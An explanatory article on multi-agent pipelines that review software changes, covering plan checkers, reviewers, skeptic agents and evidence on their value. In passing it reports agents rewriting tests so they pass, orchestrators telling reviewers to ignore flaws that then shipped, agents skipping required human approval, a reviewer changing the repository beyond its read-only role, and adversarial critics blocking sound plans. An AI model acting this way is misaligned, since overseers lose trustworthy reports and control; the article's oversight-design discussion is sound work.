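# Multi-agent review pipelines for software changes: plan checking, skeptic agents and the evidence on whether they catch errors

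## What is a multi-agent review pipeline, and how does a change pass through it?

In a multi-agent review pipeline, several AI agents work on the same software change in different roles. One agent plans the change, and another looks for reasons the plan would fail. A third writes the code, and others read the code and check the coding agent's report on it. Human programmers have reviewed each other's work for decades before letting it into a product. These pipelines follow the same practice, but language models (the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT) fill most of the roles.

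An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the agent's *context*, the text the model works from. The context holds the agent's instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its commands and its own earlier messages. Its size is limited, so in a long session the program replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. A fresh context holds none of the earlier conversation. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent or a script starts for a single bounded job. It has its own context and permissions, and usually returns only its final report. The *orchestrator* is the agent or script that starts the subagents, passes material between them and applies the stopping rules.

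A *repository* stores the code and every saved version of it, called a *commit*. A *diff* is the exact list of lines that a change adds and removes. A *pull request* is a diff that someone submits for review and for merging into the shared code. A *test* is a short program that runs some piece of the code and fails if the result is wrong. A test is better evidence when somebody has watched it fail first. *Superpowers*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives an example in which a network client must stop repeating a kind of request that is unsafe to send twice. The new test checks that the client makes only one call. It fails at first because the client makes three, and it passes after the fix. Since the first run showed that the test can detect the fault, the second shows that the change removed it.

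### Why divide the work?

A team does not have to split a job among agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plans and edits in a single context by default, which Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes as highly effective for many coding tasks. On long jobs, though, an agent may declare a security review finished after 35 of 50 items. It also tends to favour its own results when asked to judge them, and it loses track of the original goal as summaries replace the early conversation, so an instruction like "don't do X" drops out. Anthropic gives no rates for these failures, and it sells the extra tokens (the units of text that models read and write) that separate agents use. Still, the same post says most ordinary coding tasks do not need a panel of five reviewers.

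Of the reasons for dividing work, the one that teachers and vendors give most often concerns justification. An agent that has just written a change still has in its context every argument for writing it that way. Ask it whether it missed anything, and in the words of UT Austin's *Sequential subagents* "agreement is the easy continuation". A reviewer that starts from the diff never had that story in front of it. The slides are careful about how far this goes: a fresh context is not automatically smarter, and the label "reviewer" does not by itself define a useful job. They offer a decision rule. Start a second agent when

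p × C > R,

where p is the chance that it finds something independently, C is the cost of missing that thing, and R is the cost of the review. With invented numbers, say a missed fault costs $500 to clean up and a review costs $2. At p = 5% the review is worth $25. At p = 0.2% it is worth $1, and the team should skip it. If the second agent reads the same account and repeats the same work, p heads towards zero.

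The rule leaves out false alarms, which also cost money. They were a problem in Superpowers, a free set of instructions for coding agents by the programmer Jesse Vincent and his colleagues at Prime Radiant. *Superpowers v5.0.4*, a release note that Claude (2026) wrote at Vincent's request, describes plan reviewers that objected when one section had less detail than another or when checkbox marks were missing. Every objection forced another round of reading and editing, and reviewing a complex specification could use more tokens than writing it.

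Another reason is the amount of material. A subagent with one task needs that task, the parts of the code it touches and the project-wide rules. Vincent's *subagent-driven-development skill (obra/superpowers)*, the instruction file for this part of the system, describes a Superpowers session in which the message that started a subagent had grown to 42,000 characters, 99% of them pasted history. The UT Austin slides recommend passing files rather than summaries, because a summary of a summary first loses the source links, the qualifications and the open questions.

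But a team can cut too much from what it gives reviewers. Vincent had a model run overnight experiments on his pipeline, which he reports in *Superpowers 6* (2026), a post on his blog Massively Parallel Procrastination. In one experiment, five reviewers received the diff and the project-wide rules but not the task description. None noticed the gap. They treated the rules as the specification and returned confident verdicts on whether the code met it. With only five reviewers, the result is compatible with a true rate of noticing of up to about 45%, but the failure is serious because the orchestrator receives a verdict that looks the same as a well-founded one.

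The last reason is permissions. A reviewer does not need to edit files, so a team can deny it that ability. Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the Superpowers release notes, describes a reviewer that switched the repository to another version while looking around, which left later commits attached to no branch. Superpowers has told its reviewers to work read-only since June 2026, but the instruction is only in the prompt of a general-purpose subagent, so it cannot by itself prevent a write. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can also set which tools each kind of subagent has, which is a firmer barrier. For the implementer, an Anthropic training course recommends using a hook, a small program that can refuse an agent's action, to block edits to test files during a fix. Otherwise, the agent could make a test pass by rewriting it instead of fixing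 the code.

Tight permissions have a drawback too, because they can stall an unattended run. Elasky's *A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals* reports that when Claude Code runs unattended for hours, powerful command-line tools tend to trigger requests for human approval, and all work stops until someone responds. He therefore limits subagents to the built-in tools and lets the main agent replace a stuck subagent with one that has wider permissions.

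### From simulated companies to products

Two research systems made role division well known in 2023. ChatDev, by Qian and colleagues, simulated a small software company whose agents had titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. The agents worked through design, coding and testing by talking in pairs. MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues, used similar titles, but its agents talked less freely and instead exchanged structured documents, such as requirements and interface designs. Both systems typically turned a short request into a small new program. Later products work on large existing repositories, where a change can break code in files its author never opened.

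Google added a reviewing role to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025. Google's *Critic Agent* (2025) announced that every proposed change would go through adversarial review before completion, and traced the idea to actor-critic learning, a training method in which one component acts and another evaluates. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, stress that this review happens before the user sees the code. Google's critic reads code and reports defects, whereas "critic" elsewhere often means an agent that judges a reviewer's findings.

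At first, the critic received Jules's complete output and returned comments without correcting anything itself, according to heise online's *Peer review for Google Jules*. Jules then revised the code and resubmitted it until the critic was satisfied. In one example, the critic returned code that passed all its tests but contained a subtle logic error, with the comment that it "fails on unseen inputs". On this account, the quality of the result is limited by the critic's judgement of when to stop. ITPro's *Google's new Jules coding agent is free to use for anyone* reported that Google wanted to turn the critic into a full agent later, with a code interpreter and web search, but had set no date. A smaller update in September, described in Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (2025), gave the critic more context and showed users its analysis as it ran.

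Superpowers appeared in October 2025, when Willison's *Superpowers* described it as a bundle of working habits Vincent had accumulated. By August 2026 the project's page, Vincent and colleagues' *Superpowers*, showed about 271,000 stars (GitHub bookmarks). Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows, a feature for running large numbers of subagents from a script, in late May 2026.

### The stages and what passes between them

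A full pipeline has seven stages. Real systems merge or omit some of them, but the table shows the usual division of documents and powers.

| Stage | What the agent receives | What it may do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A sentence or ticket from a person | Read the code, ask questions | A person approves a written specification |
| Plan | The specification | Read the code, write the plan file | The plan has tasks and acceptance criteria |
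| Plan check | Specification and plan | Read | No serious objection remains, or the rounds run out |
| Implementation | One task from the plan | Read, write and run commands in a separate working copy | The implementer reports that it has finished or is stuck |
| Review | The task, the diff, the implementer's report | Read, sometimes run a test | Approval, or a cap on rounds |
| Claim check | Claims about the change, with the evidence for them | Read, sometimes run commands | Every claim has a rating |
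| Merge or return | The diff and any open findings | Merge, a power that usually stays with a person | A person merges the change or sends it back |

Each handover works better as a small contract. The *Sequential subagents* slides specify four fields: an objective, the output format, the allowed tools, and boundaries. In one sample contract, the agent must find the cause of an outdated PDF and cite the file and line as evidence. It may not edit anything, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after twelve minutes.

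### Superpowers, stage by stage

Superpowers covers most of this table, and its release notes describe past problems with unusual candor. Its orchestrator is the agent session that the user types into.

The request stage exists because short requests leave decisions unstated. The UT Austin slides on Superpowers use the example "Add retries to client.py". Somebody has to decide which failures to retry, whether the limit counts attempts or elapsed time, which operations are safe to repeat, and what observation would show that the feature is missing. Superpowers tells the agent to ask before it writes anything. The design can be a few lines in the chat for a small change or a full document for a new subsystem, but a person has to approve it in every case. Because this requirement is only an instruction to the model, the agent does not always wait. In one of the project's own test scenarios,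 it skipped the design document in 24 of 24 runs. Rewording the instructions in October 2026 reduced that to 3 of 24.

The next step is the plan, a file that must make sense to an agent that never saw the conversation. It lists the project-wide rules once and then, for every task, the files involved, what the task needs from other tasks and provides to them, the tests with their expected results, and the commands to run. Until September 2026 it also contained the complete code, which led some models to start building the whole project during planning. Vincent's team cut the code in the plans back to function signatures, test assertions and fixed values. In a rerun of the case that had prompted a complaint, planning took a quarter of the time and about a third of the tokens. The shorter plans passed nine of nine runs with deliberately planted defects, the same result as the long ones.

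Superpowers no longer follows the standard arrangement of having a separate agent check the plan. Early in 2026, a fresh subagent read each plan and could return it up to three times. In March, the project replaced this review loop with a short checklist that the planner goes through itself, looking for problems such as placeholders and tasks that do not fit the request. *Superpowers v5.0.6* (Claude, 2026) reports that the project made the change because plans had identical quality scores with and without the loop, in a comparison across five versions with five trials each. The subagent found three to five faults per run, about as many as a quick read-through did. According to the release notes, the loop took roughly 25 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the read-through.

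This result is some evidence against the argument for fresh contexts, because the agent checked its own work and did no worse. It isn't conclusive, since five trials per version could easily miss a modest difference, and the most common fault was a leftover placeholder, which doesn't take an independent reader to spot. The project also still uses separate readers for documents. Since October 2026, a fresh subagent has read the design as if it had to build it and listed what it would still need to ask. Before the first task starts, the orchestrator also compares every pair of tasks that share a file or an interface. It writes down what it found for each pair, because an earlier instruction to report only "the scan is clean" left no way to tell whether a scan had taken place.

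A script copies one task from the plan into a file and gives the path to a new subagent, the implementer. The implementer works in a separate copy of the repository, writes code and tests, runs them, commits the result and writes a report. Its closing message gives one of four statuses: done, done with concerns, needs more information, or blocked. It is not allowed to start other subagents. Some implementers used to start their own reviewers, which repeated a review that the orchestrator was about to order anyway.

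The reviewer receives the task file, the report and the diff, along with the rules that bind the project, and returns two verdicts: whether the code does what the task asked, and whether it is well made. These used to be separate jobs. In December 2025 Vincent split the review between two agents, as he explained in Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 4* (2025), with the specification reviewer going first. The order made sense, because there is little point in polishing code that does the wrong thing; *Subagent-Driven Development*, a guide to that older process, forbids starting the quality review before the specification review has passed. In June 2026 he merged them again, after tests showed that a single reviewer saved about 15% in time and tokens. (Slides and guides that describe two reviewers are therefore out of date, and so was the project's own page in August.)

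Vincent reports that the merger and other changes, such as preparing the diff in advance so that reviewers don't have to look for it, made builds up to 50% faster and 60% cheaper. The release notes give a slightly more modest figure of almost 50% fewer tokens. The evidence that quality held up is weaker than the evidence on cost. In the overnight log, the cheapest configuration passed two of three checks with planted defects, and the model running the experiments recorded that a larger set of checks was still due. The merger removed the separation between reviewers but kept the one between reviewer and author, which the argument about justification depends on.

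The same reviewer also checks the implementer's claims. Its prompt requires it to treat the implementer's report as unverified, and it must not soften a finding because the report calls a shortcut deliberate. If the diff alone cannot show whether the code meets a requirement, the reviewer flags the requirement for the orchestrator to settle. Other pipelines give claim checking to a skeptic, an agent that rates each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. A weakness of the Superpowers version is that the reviewer reruns the tests only if something in the code raises a specific doubt. Otherwise it reads the output that the implementer pasted into its report, so the evidence that all tests pass comes from the agent under review.

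Serious findings start a loop of fixes and re-reviews, limited to five rounds per task. The original implementer makes the fixes for the first three rounds because it has already worked on the code. A fresh implementer on a stronger model then takes over, on the theory that an agent that has failed three times cannot detect its own mistake. The re-reviewer checks only the listed findings and anything the fix may have broken, so that it doesn't keep raising new complaints. For each finding that remains after round five, the orchestrator can overrule the reviewer, postpone the problem, or order the smallest change that lets later tasks proceed. It must record each decision.

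This gives the orchestrator a good deal of power, which it has misused. In real sessions, orchestrators told reviewers to ignore a particular issue, or to call it minor at most, and the flaw shipped. The instructions now forbid this. They also forbid the orchestrator from overruling a finding before the fifth round, because that would let it end the loop without fixing anything.

After the last task, a reviewer on the strongest available model reads the entire set of changes once, followed by one round of fixes and one re-review. During the run, the work stops for human input in only four cases: a destructive or irreversible operation, a security-sensitive action, an effect outside the working copy (such as a merge), and a plan so broken that every way forward would be a guess. Vincent's team shortened this list after one session sat idle for almost nine hours over a question the orchestrator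 could have answered. In exchange, the final message must list every decision the orchestrator made for the person and the consequences of each if it was wrong. The person then chooses whether to merge, open a pull request or keep the branch as it is.

Elasky, by comparison, asks his main agent to come back only when the work is flawless or it has failed at least eight times. Neither he nor Vincent gives data to support his number, and both numbers look like judgements about how much to spend on a stuck task.

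### Dynamic workflows: a script in charge

In a dynamic workflow, the orchestrator is a short script in JavaScript. Claude writes it from the user's description of a job, and Claude Code runs it in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes commands that start one subagent, start one for each item in a list, or run a group at the same time and wait for all to finish. The subagents can open files and run shell commands, subject to the user's permission settings, but the script itself cannot. The script handles loops and branches and keeps the intermediate results, and the main conversation receives only the final answer.

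In a typical job, the user asks for an audit of every route in a web service. A route is an address on the server together with the code that answers requests there. One subagent lists the files. The script starts an auditor for each file, collects their findings, and starts another subagent to refute each one. Findings that survive go into the report. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* presents this cross-checking as the way a workflow reaches results that a single pass cannot. The best-known case is Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that Jarred Sumner moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days. Hundreds of agents wrote about 750,000 lines, two reviewers read each file, and a loop of fixes continued until 99.8% of the existing tests passed. Anthropic does not say how many faults the reviewers caught, and the existing tests may have done most of the checking.

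Users control a run mainly at the start. Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code shows the planned phases and asks for approval, and the user can read the script first. Once the run begins, nobody can give it new instructions. It pauses only when an agent needs a permission or the account reaches its usage limit, so a team that wants to sign off between planning and coding has to run them as separate workflows. By default, at most 16 agents run at once, and a run can start at most 1,000 in total. The script defines the stopping rule, for example "stop when the type check passes, or when two rounds in a row make no progress".

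This is the biggest practical difference from Superpowers, where the five-round limit is a line of text that the orchestrating agent has to keep in its context. In a session that a user reported in 2026, compaction cut off the part of the instructions that held the limit, and the agent ran 18 rounds of fixes on one task. Compaction does not remove a counter in a script, but a script can only do what its author foresaw. When a Superpowers reviewer cannot verify something from the diff, the orchestrator can look at the plan and decide, while a script has to follow a preset step, such as passing the question to another subagent.

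Failures in a script can also go unnoticed. When a subagent stops on an unrecoverable error, the script receives an empty result. Anthropic's sample script for auditing routes removes empty results before it returns, so a file whose auditor crashed is missing from the output, and a reader would have to count the files to notice. The company's ready-made research workflow handles failures better. When its verifiers cannot check a claim, for example because of a rate limit, the report lists the claim as unverified rather than refuted.

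### An invented example: the account lock

Suppose a company runs a service with two ways to log in. Browsers send the password to a web login route, and the phone app sends it to a separate mobile login route. Each route has its own handler, the piece of code that receives the request and answers it. Someone on the team gives a coding agent this request: "lock an account for 15 minutes after five failed logins". The planner reads the repository and returns a plan with four tasks:

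1. Store a count of failed logins for each account.
2. Increment the count in the web login handler when a login fails.
3. Refuse login while the account is locked.
4. Add tests.

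## What does a plan checker look for before any code is written?

The plan checker's job is to find out why the four-task plan for the account lock might fail, even though it looks fine at first sight. Its tasks come in a workable order, none of them is vague, and one is to write tests.

### Working backwards from the goal

Get Shit Done, an open-source workflow for Claude Code, has an unusually detailed plan checker. The workflow divides a project into phases and plans each one separately. The orchestrator runs the checker after the planner writes its plan file and again after every revision, for at most three rounds. The checker's instruction file, *gsd-plan-checker*, requires it to assume a plan is flawed until the evidence shows otherwise.

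The Get Shit Done checker starts from the goal rather than the task list, because every task can make sense while the project misses its goal. Suppose the goal is secure login and one task is to build the server's login address. The implementer could finish every task without hashing the passwords (storing them in scrambled form), because no task mentions it. The checker first determines what must be true when the phase is over, in terms a user could observe, such as "User can log in" rather than a technical step like "JWT library installed". Then it looks for the tasks that would make each statement true.

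The file has twelve numbered checks. These are the main ones, with examples adapted from the file:

| Check | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement coverage | Does every requirement have a task? | No task covers logging out |
| Task completeness | Does every task list its files, the action, a way to verify it and a condition for being done? | A task has no verification command |
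| Dependencies | Is there an order in which the work can happen? | Plan 2 waits for plan 3, which waits for plan 2 |
| Wiring | Does some task connect the parts? | One task builds a chat window, but none makes it call the server |
| Context budget | Will the work fit in the implementer's context? | Five tasks that touch twelve files |
| User's decisions | Does the plan carry out what the user decided? | The user chose cards and the plan builds a table |

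A script parses the plan file and lists missing fields. The agent then judges whether the remaining fields contain anything useful.

The budget check limits the number of tasks in a plan because an implementer's work supposedly gets worse as its context fills up. The target is two or three tasks per plan. Four trigger a warning, and five or more block the plan. *Plan Checker Agent*, a shorter documentation page, gives the same thresholds. Neither that page nor the instruction file provides measurements to support them, and one of the instruction file's sample reports contradicts them by giving a five-task plan only a warning.

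The check on the user's decisions is stricter. Before planning, the user fixes some decisions, leaves others to the planner and postpones some features. The checker must find a task for every fixed decision and object to any task that builds a postponed feature. It also searches for phrases such as "static for now" and compares the task with the decision behind it. This rule came from an incident in which a user had decided that a settings page should show costs calculated from a price table. The plan cited the decision by its number, so a checker that only looked for the number would have passed it, but the task was to display fixed labels and leave the calculation as a future enhancement.

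Every finding needs a severity. A blocker means the phase will miss its goal unless the planner fixes the problem, while a warning lets the work go ahead.

### The account lock: one fault found, one missed

The lock must refuse even the correct password after the fifth failure and accept it again 15 minutes later. Tasks 1 and 2 provide the count of failures, and task 3 refuses the login. But ordinary customers must still be able to log in, and no task ever lowers the count. Someone who mistypes a password once a month would be locked out in the fifth month, despite dozens of successful logins in between. The checker reports the missing reset after a successful login as a blocker.

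The planner extends task 2 so that the web login handler adds one to the count after a failed login and resets it to zero after a successful one. It doesn't add a fifth task because that would block the plan under the Get Shit Done thresholds. The checker passes the revised plan.

The plan is still wrong because it leaves out the mobile login route, where an attacker can keep guessing passwords without raising the count. Neither the request nor the plan mentions that route, so comparing the two can't reveal the problem. Finding it requires looking in the repository, but the Get Shit Done checker is instructed to leave the codebase to a different agent, which examines the code after implementation. Until then, the workflow depends on the planner's own research to find the mobile route.

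A careful reader can see the missing reset in the plan, but finding the missing route requires reading the existing code. Other faults depend on code that nobody has written yet. For example, if two failed logins arrive at the same moment, both handlers might read a count of three and both write four, so one failure isn't counted. A plan checker can at most ask for a test of this case.

### Reviewers that open the code

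Some plan reviewers look at the repository. The instruction file *plan-reviewer* describes one with read-only search tools and two helpers. One helper checks whether the files, functions and patterns that the plan names exist. The other, which runs on a cheaper model, checks the order of the tasks and whether two of them edit the same file. The reviewer has to confirm every objection itself, because the instructions describe a helper's flag as "a lead, not a conclusion".

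Checking a plan against the existing code can save a lot of work. In *My Automated Doubt Development Process* (2026), the developer Alex Self describes a specification from his own project that called for a history page with average scores and typical run times. A reviewing agent looked up the existing code and found that it returned only two counts and a time window, so nobody could have built the page without first extending the server.

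The same check might miss the flaw in the account lock plan. The plan names the web login handler, which exists, so the helper would find nothing wrong. To find the mobile route, an agent has to search for something the plan leaves out, for example every place where the service compares a password. The *plan-reviewer* file contains instructions to look for missing steps and overlooked dependencies, so the agent might run that search, but nothing guarantees it.

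Agents seem particularly bad at finding omissions. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 agents on 58 design proposals from Linux, Kubernetes, Python and four other open-source projects. For each proposal, the agents received the original text, the code as it stood on that date and the project's earlier proposals, and had to list the faults and suggest revisions. A panel of models then compared their answers with what the maintainers had said in the real review. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1. Omissions made up 58% of the faults, and the agents found 22.8% of the omissions on average, the lowest rate for any of the four types of fault.

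These proposals are much harder than an account lock, and the maintainers' comments are an imperfect answer key. An agent gets no credit for a valid objection that the maintainers missed, and it isn't penalized for a pointless one unless it contradicts their comments. The benchmark therefore measures missed faults far better than false alarms.

### Gates where every reviewer has a veto

Metaswarm, another set of instructions for coding agents, has several reviewers check the plan before the implementer starts. According to Metaswarm's *Orchestrated Execution Skill*, the orchestrator first goes through a checklist itself to avoid wasting reviews on obviously broken plans. Among other things, the plan must list every response a web address can give, limit resource-intensive operations, and schedule a pause for a person before any work that needs outside credentials. Three adversarial reviewers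 then read the plan, one for feasibility, one for completeness and one for scope. All three must pass it before the user sees it. Metaswarm advises against using this procedure for single-file bug fixes.

Letting every reviewer veto a plan makes false alarms more common. If each of three reviewers wrongly rejects a sound plan 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of sound plans. Protection against bad plans may not grow as much, because the reviewers check for different things. If only the completeness reviewer looks for missing steps, the other two are unlikely to catch a missing reset.

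Self also uses groups of three, but without a vote. His agents look for design problems, gaps in the documentation and hidden assumptions, and the main agent adds the relevant findings, usually 10 to 25, to the specification. For larger features he runs another group that looks for gaps and ambiguities. He then spends 15 to 60 minutes reading the result himself. He has no fixed stopping rule and relies on his own judgement. Repeated objections from one reviewer can't block this process, but the specification gets longer with every round.

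### Writing the checks along with the plan

The planner can write down how to recognise a correct result for each subtask, so the team can keep using the plan after reviewing it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system built on this idea.

VeriMAP's planner splits a problem into subtasks and works out which depend on which. For each subtask it writes an instruction, the names and formats of the inputs and outputs, and a set of checks. If the result has a definite form, a check is a short Python program that fails when the output is wrong. Otherwise it is a sentence for a verifier agent to apply. A smaller model, the executor, then carries out each subtask without seeing the overall problem. If any check fails, the executor receives the error and tries again, up to three times. If the retries fail, the planner studies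 the record and writes a new plan, still without seeing the benchmark's own tests.

One of the paper's examples is a maths problem that asks which number can never solve an equation, whatever value a parameter takes. The executor answered −2 and 2, and a generic verifier approved the answer. VeriMAP's executor made the same mistake, but the planner's check substituted both numbers into the equation and showed that −2 always solves it. The executor then corrected its answer.

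The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor, both now old models. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with each model working alone, a team of a planner and executors without a verifier, and the same team with a generic verifier. The generic verifier had tools but could judge a result only against the subtask's instruction. Two of the five benchmarks involve coding. HumanEval consists of short Python functions, and BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 problems that are more practical.

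| System | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.1% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 90.2% | 36.5% |
| Planner and executors, no verifier | 78.9% | 28.4% |
| Planner and executors, generic verifier | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 91.2% | 31.1% |
| VeriMAP | 93.9% | 40.5% |

VeriMAP clearly beats the other teams. On the harder benchmark, it solved 60 problems and GPT-4.1 alone solved 54, a difference that could easily be chance. Without replanning, VeriMAP did worse than GPT-4.1 alone. The result also depends on the planner. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 89.0% of HumanEval, compared with 95.5% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it trailed Claude Sonnet 4 alone by a similar margin. The executor in these runs was still GPT-4o-mini, a weaker coder, which may explain part of the gap.

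Xu and colleagues also counted the verifiers' mistakes. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier had 71.6% false accepts and no false rejects, while VeriMAP's checks had 23.0% false accepts and 21.6% false rejects. These percentages appear to be shares of all 148 problems, not of the wrong or right solutions alone. The team with the generic verifier failed on 106 problems, or 71.6% of the total, so its verifier apparently approved everything. VeriMAP's checks approved 34 of 88 wrong solutions and rejected 32 of 60 right ones. On these numbers, 45% of the solutions VeriMAP approved were right, as were 37% of those it rejected. Its final verdict was therefore a poor guide to which solutions to trust, even if the error messages had helped the executor.

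VeriMAP doesn't review the plan itself, so its checks miss whatever the planner missed. If the planner overlooks the mobile login route, it will write checks only for the web handler, and they will all pass.

### Cheap to change, easy to stall

The argument for checking plans early is that mistakes take less work to fix. To fix the missing reset, the planner rewrote one line. If a reviewer had found it after implementation, someone would have had to change the handler and its tests and then repeat the review. The difference can be much greater for larger designs. One of the *SLR-Eval* proposals was meant to stop a deadlock in Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to machines. Suppose two jobs each need four processors and the cluster has four. If each job gets two, both wait forever. The proposal's reviewers noticed that the design still handed out processors one at a time, so the deadlock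 could still happen. Within a year, the feature and its supporting parts took at least 23 merged pull requests and about 32,800 changed lines.

On the other side are the false alarms. With their cost included, the rule from the UT Austin slides becomes

p × S > R + f × W,

where p and R are, as before, the chance of finding a fault and the cost of the check, S is what the team saves by finding the fault now and not later, f is the chance of a needless objection, and W is the cost of dealing with one. With invented numbers, say p is 10%, S is $40, R is $1 and W is $4. The check brings in $4 on average. It costs $3 if half the plans draw a needless objection, and $5 if all of them do.

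An agent told to find faults will often raise false alarms. Four Signals' *I Told My LLM Critic to Be Adversarial* (2026) summarises a case reported by the developer Debashish Ghosal. After he told a plan critic to be adversarial, it began to block plans for not being thorough enough and wrongly escalated 16 goals. He rewrote the prompt with explicit rules on severity and added a filter in ordinary code. The filter lets a finding block a plan only if it belongs to one of four categories: unsafe order of steps, weak rollback (no good way to undo a change), unverified dependencies, and feasibility. It turns all other findings into warnings. In 92 later runs the critic issued 132 blockers, all within the four categories.

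The filter guarantees that last result, so it isn't evidence that the critic's judgement improved. According to the summary, all 132 blockers concerned real defects, but it doesn't explain how Ghosal established this. In the account-lock example, the filter would probably reduce the checker's one good finding to a warning, because a missing reset doesn't obviously fit any of the four categories. It's hard to suppress a critic's complaints about completeness without also suppressing its reports of omissions, which were the most common type of fault in *SLR-Eval*.

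Revisions can go wrong too. When agents in *SLR-Eval* correctly identified a fault, their proposed changes met only 47% of the maintainers' criteria for fixing it. A planner that accepts every suggestion may end up with a longer plan that isn't much better. Self still gets 15 to 35 findings from his first review of the finished code, despite all the earlier checks. Without a comparison, we can't tell how many he would get if he skipped those checks.

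If the same faults keep recurring in plans, fixing the planner may take less work than correcting each plan. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that plans how to reproduce published research. An agent proposed better planning instructions based on earlier failures, and a person approved them. The share of first drafts with a sound structure rose from 37.5% to 95%. The test used the same 40 inputs that had prompted the changes, so new inputs might show a smaller gain.

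### Has anyone tested plan review by itself?

A clean test would give the same plans to the same implementer, with and without a checker, and score the code with hidden tests. Few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design. One of the closest is the small Superpowers comparison, in which a review loop made no difference to plan quality.

In January 2026, Google gave Jules a second agent that criticises and refines any plan that no person will approve. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports the most favourable figure, a 9.5% reduction in task failures. If that reduction is relative, a 20% failure rate would fall to about 18%. Google doesn't say what counts as a failure, how many tasks it compared or whether anything else changed at the same time.

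*VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study, tried a plan judge on tasks posed as questions, and the judge rejected all five plans it reviewed. The rejections were arguably right, since only one of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. But because the judge never approved a plan, the study can't show that it can tell a good plan from a bad one.

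Most other studies test planning without a plan checker. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared agents with and without planning and found that planning made weaker models more accurate but mainly cut costs for stronger ones. TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, measures the effect of adding a planner. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, have agents review both plans and code but report only the combined effect. In one case, reviewing the plan led to a patch that went beyond the issue it was meant to fix.

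*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix real bugs, using four models and eight versions of a general work plan (find the code, reproduce the bug, fix it, test the fix). Agents did worse without the standard plan, and worse still with a poor one, so catching a poor plan should help. However, adding sensible steps early on, such as running the existing tests first, could also lower the success rate, and plan critics tend to ask for such additions.

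In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested advice given just before an agent's first edit to the source code. They took 223 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports scored by hidden tests. They restored each attempt to a point shortly before that edit and let the agent continue. The agent solved 9 of the 223 with no advice, 13 with a prompt to reconsider its reasoning, 12 with a plan from a separate copy of the same model, and 79 with a plan from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

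The Sol planner wrote a new plan without access to the edit the agent was about to make, so this isn't plan checking. But the results suggest that a separate planning role does little by itself, and that most of the gain comes from a better model. With plans from a weaker planner, the agent failed 26 of the 178 tasks it had originally solved, compared with 10 when it resumed without a plan. A team that uses the same model to write and check its plans would probably gain little from the check.

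A good plan does not guarantee good code. One programmer interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how people plan with coding agents, had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the implementation. Another had already read the plan and barely looked at the finished code.

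## How does a skeptic agent decide that a claim is verified, unverified or contradicted?

Suppose the implementer has finished the account lock. It followed the revised plan, which still leaves out the mobile login route. Its report ends with four claims: five failed logins lock the account, the lock covers every login route, the lock ends after 15 minutes, and login is no slower than before. A busy person may read only those lines before merging. A skeptic takes them one at a time and checks each against evidence. (Some projects use the word differently. SkillsMP's *Skeptic*, an instruction file for a tool called Bug Hunter, describes an agent that challenges other agents' bug reports.)

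### From a report to a list of claims

The skeptic first collects claims from the plan, the implementer's report and the comments in the code. A comment such as "safe to call twice" is a claim, and later programmers will rely on it. Open Skill Index's *skeptic-pass*, a set of instructions for reviewing proposals, also lists claims of absence, such as "This won't affect…". These are easy to overlook because they sound like reassurance. The same file warns against doubting everything equally, so the skeptic should concentrate on claims that affect whether the change is accepted.

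The skeptic agent then restates each claim so that a test could show it to be false. "Login is no slower" becomes testable once it names a measurement, such as the median response time of the web login before and after the change. "The lock is robust" can't be tested until somebody says what would count as a failure. The *skeptic-pass* file has a separate grade, "unfalsifiable", for such claims, and it makes sense to ask the implementer to reword or drop them.

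Rewording a claim to make it checkable can also narrow it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The checkable version covers only emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of a policy. That version could be true even if the original claim is false, so a skeptic agent should show the original wording next to the version it tested.

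Next, the skeptic identifies what would disprove the claim and looks for it. Tessl's *fact-checking*, a copy of the instructions that the open-source project Squad gives its agents, instructs the agent to ask what would disprove each claim and to test rival explanations. Tessl's *Skeptic Verifier*, a separate instruction file, recommends "the shortest path to disproof". Looking for disproof first matters because a skeptic that starts by looking for support will quickly find the tests the implementer wrote to show that the code works.

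Some systems give each claim its own agent. According to skills.sh's *fact check*, the orchestrator starts these agents in groups of five and gives each one the claim's exact wording, the file and line where it appears, and the source or command to check it against.

Finally, the skeptic attaches its evidence and assigns a rating. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) distinguishes whether evidence shows a fact directly, without guesswork about what happened elsewhere, from whether it covers the whole claim. The paper also lists states that a judge must not confuse, such as planned and executed, attempted and succeeded, or claimed and actual verification. For example, "I ran the tests" in a report is only a claimed verification, while the recorded output of the command is evidence of an actual one.

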